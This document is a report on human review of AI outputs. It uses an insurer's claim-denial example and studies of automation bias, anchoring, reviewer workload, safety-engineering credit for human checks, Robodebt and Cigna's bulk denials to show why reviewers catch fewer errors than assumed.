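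Yorke points out that part of this may come from how the procedure extracts the score. When a model reasons before it answers, the procedure may read a probability from a point before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident in general. The human coding is also open to dispute, and Yorke did not observe any reviewers. But a deployer could easily make the same extraction mistake and would not be able to detect it from accuracy figures.

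### Routing that also says where to look

As well as selecting cases for review, a routing rule can flag the part of the file that looks wrong, which may save more time than better ranking does. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. Caseworkers and applicants make most of the errors in this setting, and the AI system helps to find them before the state pays. Under a new law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

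The simulation compared three ways to direct reviewers. A statistical risk score picked out cases likely to contain an error, but the reviewer still had to search for the error. AI flags pointed to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that did not match a payslip. In the combined method, reviewers checked flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then searched the others.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much review time as the combined method.

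AI flags alone did worst because some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI system has nothing to compare. The insurer's missing page poses a similar problem. The number of jurisdictions the system could rescue alone ranged from 14 to all 27, depending on which errors Chohlas-Wood assumed it could detect.

The sevenfold saving depends on assumed figures. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI system flags 80% of the errors visible to it, that 80% of its flags are real errors, and that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. If ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time, the cost ratio would fall from seven to 2.8. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every assumption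 tested, so the finding that it saves money looks fairly robust, but the size of the saving is too uncertain to use in a budget.

A reviewer who finds an error may also be unable to correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and compared two rules for choosing which 20% to review. The first rule chose the answers most likely to be wrong. The second also considered how easily a reviewer could correct the answer from the evidence and how serious the error was. Both rules left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum possible with that limit. After corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained wrong under the first rule and 72% under the second.

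Park and colleagues work for a company, planted the errors themselves and used automatic corrections instead of human ones. Their second rule also left more of the severe errors in place, because those were harder to repair. At the insurer, a reviewer who cannot correct a claim might still be able to hold it, so the share she acts on depends partly on what the insurer lets her do.

### What the review costs

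At six minutes each, the insurer's 4,000 monthly reviews take 400 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs at 160 hours a month. They stop about 108 wrong denials, or one for every 3.7 hours of reviewing. Reviewing the other 6,000 recommendations would take 600 more hours a month and stop about 46 more wrong denials, or one for every 13 hours. Whether the extra reviewing is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong denial harms a patient.

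If the insurer has only 300 hours, it can review 3,000 recommendations for six minutes each or 4,000 for four and a half minutes each. The first option reduces coverage, and the second probably reduces the share of errors that reviewers catch. Management should tell the board which it has chosen, because 300 hours is not enough to review all 4,000 carefully.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many hours of human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 outputs a month and six minutes per review, the difference is 96 hours a month.

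Growth in volume can undo an improvement in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so it approves 50% more harmful applications than before. If the same happened at the insurer, there would be 30,000 recommendations a month, including 450 wrong denials, and its 400 hours of review would cover 13% of recommendations instead of 40%.

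The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers on pairs of faces, including pairs of different people whom one of four commercial face-recognition systems would wrongly match. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but did worse on the ones the systems still made at stricter security settings. How well the volunteers did also depended on which system had made the error, although the four were about equally accurate.

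The volunteers had no training in comparing faces. They did not see the system's verdict, so they were not simply deferring to it. The errors that remained were harder for people too. Suppose an update halves the insurer's wrong denials to 150 but the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. Then 114 wrong denials get through, which is fewer than the 192 before the update but more than the 96 a board would expect if it assumed the detection rate had stayed the same.

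### The errors that reviewers add

The formula counts only the errors that review fails to remove. It leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer suspects a correct output, and wrong overrides, in which the reviewer then changes it. Edakoth and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made face recognition worse by overruling correct matches.

At the insurer, 210 of the 4,000 reviewed recommendations are wrong denials, and the other 3,790 are assumed to be correct. If reviewers doubt one in ten of the correct recommendations and spend 20 minutes on the phone to settle each doubt, these false alarms take another 126 hours a month. If reviewers wrongly change 3% of the correct recommendations, they create about 114 new errors while removing 108.

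The two totals are not directly comparable because the errors cause different harms. If a reviewer approves a treatment the policy doesn't cover, the insurer loses money, but if she wrongly changes an approval to a denial, a patient may lose treatment. The reviewer in this example leaves the insurer with slightly more errors than it had before, even though she is right on 97% of correct outputs. Wrong outputs are so rare that she adds more errors by overriding correct ones than she removes. A detection rate therefore means little without the rate of wrong overrides.

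### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

One way to raise a 60% detection rate is to add a second reviewer. If the first misses 40% of wrong denials and the second misses 40% of those, 16% get past both, and detection rises to 84%. The insurer would then expect 149 wrong denials to get through instead of 192.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar argument for pairing a person with an AI checker. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, multiplying their miss rates (20% and 30%) suggests that both miss only 6%. The argument holds only when the two tend to miss different things.

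Reviewers who look at the same screen often miss the same errors. Suppose that in 30 of every 100 wrong denials, nothing on the screen reveals that a page is missing. The first reviewer catches 60 of the other 70. An equally good second reviewer catches about nine of the ten detectable errors that remain, but none of the hidden 30. Together they catch 69%, rather than the 84% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer therefore stops 15 more wrong denials a month instead of 43, and 177 still get through.

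AI checkers can also make the same mistakes as each other. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same answer to 191 of the questions, and that answer differed from the human coders'. Treating the eight configurations as independent would have made those answers look almost certain.

After the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, a group from industry and the regulators wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). It notes that a checker may be reluctant to question a colleague, or may assume that an experienced one has done the job properly.

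In one example, a second worker confirms that a valve is closed but relies on the first worker to say which valve to check. The second worker can discover that the valve is open, but not that it is the wrong valve. Under the standards, an analyst considers what the checker can see that the first person could not, and grades the check by how much the two people depend on each other. If the answer is in doubt, the analyst should claim no reduction in risk.

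*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) is stricter still about staff mistakes. When one member of a workgroup makes a mistake, the paper doesn't count anyone else in that group, including the supervisor, as a safeguard against it, because people who work together come to trust each other. Checkers count only if they belong to a separately staffed group, have an incentive to find mistakes, and are shown by audits to work independently. By that standard, the insurer would do better to have its second reviewer get the records directly from the hospital than to have two people read the same summary.

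### How much credit safety engineers give to a person

Engineers in the chemical industry use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate the risk of an accident to roughly the nearest factor of ten, by working out how often each safeguard would fail when needed. Bridges and Clark give the normal figure for a person responding to an alarm as one failure in ten. They estimate that the rate might be one in 20 under ideal conditions, but analysts round this up to one in ten.

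Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses similar numbers. HSE's *Control systems* gives one failure in ten as typical of a well-designed system and one in 100 as the best achievable, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk must meet the stricter standards that apply to automatic safety systems. But *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies count no risk reduction from alarms, while others count a hundredfold reduction.

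Even the ordinary tenfold credit has conditions. The fuel-storage standards and Bridges and Clark between them require that:

- the whole response fits into the time before the point of no return, which Bridges and Clark normally want to be at least 20 minutes;
- somebody is always present to respond;
- the alarm is clear, has high priority and does not get lost among others;
- written instructions give the correct response, and operators practise it;
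- the alarm and the response do not depend on the equipment that has failed.

Bridges and Clark argue that a company must validate the figure, preferably with drills, because a procedure and a training programme are not enough to justify it. They calculate that testing 20 operators on 130 alarm responses once a year would take each operator about 22 hours, or roughly 1% of working time. Poor conditions can also make the figure invalid, since fatigue alone can raise error rates by up to 20 times.

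The insurer's review fails to stop 64% of wrong denials, far more than 10%, and it lacks the alarm that the 10% figure depends on. A 10% failure rate is therefore better treated as the best result to expect from this kind of review than as a default, and a board should question any proposal that assumes it without measurements. Even at that rate, 30 wrong denials a month would reach patients.

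## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

The insurer's reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong denials they see and miss the other 84 each month. Carelessness may explain a few of these misses, but experiments on doctors, teachers and bank staff suggest that people also miss errors because of what the machine shows them, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong.

### Two forms of automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Suppose the insurer's software warns reviewers when it detects a missing document. A reviewer who sees no warning, and so doesn't check whether the file is complete, makes an error of omission. If the screen reads "deny: experimental treatment" and she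 agrees, although the policy covers the treatment, she makes an error of commission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that measured errors of omission in breast screening. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI system missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye tracking showed that readers with AI support looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Some of them probably never saw the evidence, so better judgement would not have helped. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 32-point fall does not predict the effect in an ordinary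 clinic.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether radiologists follow wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

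| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The fall from 80% to 20% that Sánchez reports combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare the results with radiologists working without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

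*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' results with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in the same 20 brain scans both times. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. Together with the mammography results, these findings suggest that experience protects reviewers from wrong advice, though not reliably.

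### Anchoring on the answer seen first

Anchoring means a person's judgement stays close to the first answer she sees. It requires no special trust in machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right and deserved 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers didn't have to mark them.

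| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label left teachers further from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues estimate this effect at 0.3 of a mark, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 of a mark, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

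The teachers corrected too little under either label, and this matters more than which label they saw. Accepting the suggested 5 would have left them three marks from the fair answer. Even with the solution in front of them, they removed only about half of that error when the suggested mark was harsh, and less when it was lenient. The remaining error can't all be attributed to anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion and some teachers may have rewarded effort. But a reviewer who notices an error may still correct only part of it. At the insurer, she might change a denial into approval for half the course of treatment.

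A wrong denial resembles a harsh mark, so the reason teachers let harsh AI marks stand matters to the insurer. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI grader seem competent. Their evidence is thin because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both versions. The asymmetry is still a good reason to measure separately how often reviewers catch wrong denials and wrong approvals.

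### Errors that look right

Some errors are much easier to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Each worker checked ten tables, and only the last seven counted towards the results, four with errors and three without.

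The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of errors in which the figure came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions to detect, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

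The insurer's equivalent errors might be a misspelled drug name, a treatment date from another claim, and a policy exclusion that the system quotes accurately but applies to the wrong treatment. An average detection rate of 60% could combine very good results on the first two with poor results on the third, which may well be the error that causes patients to lose their treatment. Management should therefore report detection rates by type of error.

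Language models can make errors of the third kind in confident, well-organised prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent wording leads people to trust an output too much, but the studies reviewed did not test this directly. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they carry a similar risk, because a reviewer who sees a reference to clause 14 may assume that the clause settles the matter. Software can confirm that clause 14 exists and says what the system quotes, but someone still has to decide whether it applies.

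*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research showing that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently. This fits the results of Beck and colleagues. Reviewers may therefore be weakest on the complicated claims where the insurer most needs them.

### When errors are rare

The insurer's reviewers see 4,000 recommendations each month, and 210 of them, or about one in 19, are wrong denials. At six minutes a claim, a reviewer sees a wrong denial roughly every two hours. If she accepted every recommendation without reading it, she would still be right about 95% of the time but would catch no wrong denials. Overall accuracy is therefore a nearly useless measure of her work, and she learns from experience that agreeing is nearly always safe.

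Kahn and colleagues say that people with automation bias watch both the system and the task less closely. Their example is Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 and praised it in an email. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits", he wrote. He said he missed them because he was busy with emails and calls.

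Errors are usually more common in experiments than in ordinary work, because researchers need enough of them to count. The AI system was wrong in four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the 2023 experiment, and in every exercise the Greek teachers saw. The disease is often more common than in practice, too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, whereas German screening finds about six cancers per 1,000 women. If attention fades as errors become rarer, detection rates in ordinary work will be lower than in these experiments.

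Beck and colleagues varied workers' early experience by showing some of them three correct figures at the start and others three wrong ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. The result is mildly reassuring about first impressions, but three tables are too few to show how reviewers would behave after three months of correct recommendations.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real work. The study followed 461,818 women in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. An AI system tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists who chose to use it could see the tag in their worklist. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the system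 left unclassified.

When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, the clinics found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the system tagged as normal, or 13 per 100,000. When neither radiologist used it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The lower rate with AI is consistent with radiologists looking less carefully at examinations tagged "normal". But the numbers of cancers are small, the comparison is unadjusted, and radiologists decided when to use the system, so the difference could have another cause. Overall, the clinics found more cancers in the group with AI.

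### Reviewers who ignore the machine

People don't always defer to AI. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre's study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of job or loan applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they picked those who had performed well or repaid generously.

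About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI system that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI groups what their system did, and told the group with the generic system that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

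The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither very much. Even when the AI system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

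Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. Those using the fair system showed no such preference, and those using the generic system favoured men. The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. If a system is always biased in the same direction, a small influence on each decision adds up over thousands of cases, even with a reviewer who overrules it half the time and may look independent. The insurer would have to compare outcomes for different groups of patients to detect this, because counting overrides would not reveal it.

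In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

### Where people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

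The average hides a large split. When people alone were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
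| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI system. They did not test this, but it would explain why reviewers who are worse at the task than the system judge its outputs poorly. An organisation may still have sound legal or safety reasons to keep a person in charge of a task that the system does better. In that case, it should check that the reviewer prevents the most serious errors, because overall accuracy may fall.

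Breast screening provides the strongest contrary evidence from real work. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and cut reading workload by 44%. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent higher-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support.

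The trial found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women that caused symptoms before the next screening with AI support, and 1.76 without. The rate with AI support should have been higher if the software had made radiologists miss more cancers, so the trial showed no sign of that effect. This is compatible with the small experiment in which detection of AI-missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, because reviewers can do worse on the cancers the software misses and still find more in total if it helps them find enough of the others.

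In the German screening programme, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that AI support raised cancer detection by 17.6%, without increasing the rate at which clinics recalled women for further tests. Radiologists first read the mammograms with no suspicious regions marked. If a radiologist judged them normal but the system classified them as highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The study was observational and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the 17.6% estimate depends on statistical adjustment for those choices.

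Three features of these programmes probably matter: radiologists can do the job unaided, the alert points to a particular spot they can inspect in a minute or two, and the system mostly supplies something the person overlooked. By contrast, Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez hypothesises that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a modest improvement from GPT-4 in a later trial, so this gap may depend on the task and the set-up.

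The screening results show that an AI system can catch many of the errors people make. A board should be wary of a proposal that cites them as evidence that a reviewer will catch most of the errors in a system's finished recommendations, because the roles are reversed. The insurer could copy the screening arrangement by having claims staff decide each claim and having the system flag possible errors, but staff would then have to decide all 10,000 claims.

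### How far the experiments carry over

Most of the experiments were artificial. Participants worked for an hour or less, their mistakes harmed nobody, and they couldn't call a hospital to check something they doubted. Professionals who know the work and are accountable for the result might do better, but they might also do worse, because the experiments leave out the pressure of a backlog and of managers who dislike overrides.

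Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, which is some reason not to dismiss results from online workers. But the size of any effect depends heavily on the task, the error rate and the design of the screen, so an insurer can't assume its reviewers will catch errors at the rate measured in a mammography study. The experiments are best used to decide what to test.

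### What helps a reviewer

A reviewer who judges the case before seeing the AI system's answer cannot anchor on it. The German alerts work this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening study in which radiologists never saw the system's result. Examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them, and this outperformed conventional reading. Neither study compared judging before seeing the AI's answer with judging after, so the order may not explain the results. The insurer's reviewer would probably need more than six minutes to reach her own decision from the hospital's request, so this approach may suit only the urgent claims.

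Explanations alone have not reliably helped reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often kept their own answer or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to say how large that effect was.

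Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Typically, participants did 30 tasks in one session and never learned the correct answers. Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions that gave this feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

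That makes feedback promising, but it is unproven because none of the studies compared participants who were given it with participants who were not. It is also hard to arrange, because the insurer's reviewers hear about a wrong denial only if the patient appeals, perhaps weeks later. Management could create feedback by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations against full hospital records and showing each reviewer what she missed.

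Training people to be wary of AI does not reliably prevent them from being misled by it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A plain warning has some effect on what people notice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants warned about possible errors later said they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Participants who said they had detected errors did not necessarily correct them. Those who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI system as more helpful, so a board can learn very little about error detection from reviewers' satisfaction.

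Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no meaningful effect. A better incentive might do more, since the bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it. But no bonus helps reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise an error.

Workers missed more errors when disagreeing took more effort. Half of them had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%). For the insurer, fewer false alarms would not make up for more missed errors, because a false alarm means 20 minutes on the phone, while a missed error can leave a patient without her treatment. Many approval screens similarly require one click to accept an output and a written justification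 to reject it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one person flag errors and another correct them. They did not test that arrangement, but the insurer could try it cheaply.

The choice of reviewer also seems to matter, and an enthusiast who championed the system is probably a poor one. Beck and colleagues had measured some workers' attitudes to AI a week earlier, and the more sceptical of these workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. In the Greek experiment, the AI label affected harsh marks mainly among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, but Goulas and colleagues urge caution about comparing these groups.

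Competence at the task is a safer criterion for choosing reviewers than attitude, because human-AI combinations did much better when the people outperformed the AI system. The insurer can measure competence by having prospective reviewers decide a few hundred old claims without the system, including the complicated kinds that the routing rule will send them, and comparing their results with the system's on the same claims.

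## How workload, weak authority and lost skill disable review

A reviewer who does well when tested on old claims can still fail in her daily work, because her employer decides how long she has for each case, what she can see, whether she may overrule the system, and what happens to her if she does. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can keep human oversight in name while its reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to scrutinise anything.

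Several of these conditions can fail at once. EDPS reports that in Poland's employment offices, where some managers prohibited overrides, client advisers also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system. The system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, and the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

### Time and information

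The time a review needs depends on the judgement it involves. As EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. At the insurer, a reviewer might spend one of her six minutes opening the hospital's request, two finding the policy clause, two comparing them and one recording her decision. If a rise in volume leaves her only three minutes, she can still open the request and record a decision. She will probably skip the comparison, which is the step that catches errors, and the log won't show that she skipped it.

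In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer the system marked too generously, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops explored participants' experiences and needs, so they do not show that selective checking catches more errors.

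Checking an AI system's work properly can take more time than the system saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall says commercial pressure makes it easy to leave out the 11 hours. A board should therefore check that the business case includes review hours, because if they are missing, either the savings are overstated or nobody intends to do the reviewing.

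Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the evidence or doesn't know how to interpret it. At the insurer, she might see only the system's summary of a claim, which can't tell her what was on a page the system never received. Police and judges in Spain's Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but according to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the score. Some reportedly followed it without evaluating it critically.

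Reviewers need the underlying records even when the system explains its recommendation. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

### Authority and penalties

Reviewers can lack effective authority even when the screen has an override button. They may need a manager's consent to use it, or may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. The EDPS adds that reviewers may fear the consequences of overriding the system, especially if it later turns out to have been right.

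A workload target can penalize reviewers for disagreeing, even if nobody reprimands them or tells them to accept wrong denials. Suppose the insurer expects ten reviews an hour. A reviewer who doubts a denial and spends 20 minutes on the phone to the hospital falls more than three claims behind, and three such calls leave her ten claims short for the day. Her figures suffer each time she investigates, while the benefit goes to a patient she will never meet.

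Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is an example of this on a national scale. The system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

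The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety arrangements. According to American Banker, 34% chose automation bias, 27% misaligned incentives and 21% a skills gap. The survey measures opinion, not how often reviews fail, and the categories overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer says people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

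Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify their decisions in their own words. The insurer should ask for these justifications whether a reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing, though writing them would use up some of the six minutes. The insurer could also count a doubtful claim towards the reviewer's target as soon as she puts it on hold, so that making a phone call no longer puts her behind.

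### How the reviewer ends up with the blame

Suppose the insurer cuts review time to three minutes and stops its reviewers from phoning hospitals, but still records each denial under a reviewer's name. One reviewer fails to notice that a page is missing, and a patient loses her treatment. An investigator will find the reviewer's name and the time of approval in the file, but not the names of the manager who set the target or the executive who ended the phone calls.

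The EDPS warns organisations against adding a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how people hand the work of judging to the system but remain accountable. Blaming the reviewer is unfair and leads to the wrong remedy. If the insurer disciplines or replaces her, whoever reviews the next case will have the same three minutes and will probably miss the same kind of error.

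Some failures that look personal also start with the employer. Faas and colleagues say an effective overseer needs self-control, which includes not being exhausted. Employers set the shifts and working conditions. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators, who have seconds to judge each item, including scenes of violence and child abuse, and often have no psychological support.

The insurer can reduce the problem by making the head of claims, who owns the review specification, answerable for the time, access and authority reviewers have. It can also let reviewers mark a case as "not reviewed" when they lacked the time or the records. Such cases should go on hold, and management should not count them as reviewed in its reports to the board.

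### Bulk denials at Cigna

The best-documented example of reviewers having too little time comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for certain tests and procedures. Software compared the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair was not an approved combination, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who could approve the denial.

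In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on the process from internal records and interviews with former staff. According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 94 doctors working full time for two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials in ten seconds.

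Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna also says on its website that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures and that it pays 94% of these claims automatically. It says it applies PxDx only after treatment, so nobody goes without care.

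If the records are right, a doctor who spent about 1.2 seconds on a review could hardly have caught a mistake. Even by Cigna's account, the doctor was looking at much the same information that the software had just compared. The short review time doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since a simple mismatch of codes might often justify a denial, and the 94% figure doesn't show whether they were correct.

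At least one denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a patient's deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient had no previously documented deficiency, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An error rate can't be calculated from one case, or from appeals, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, according to ProPublica.

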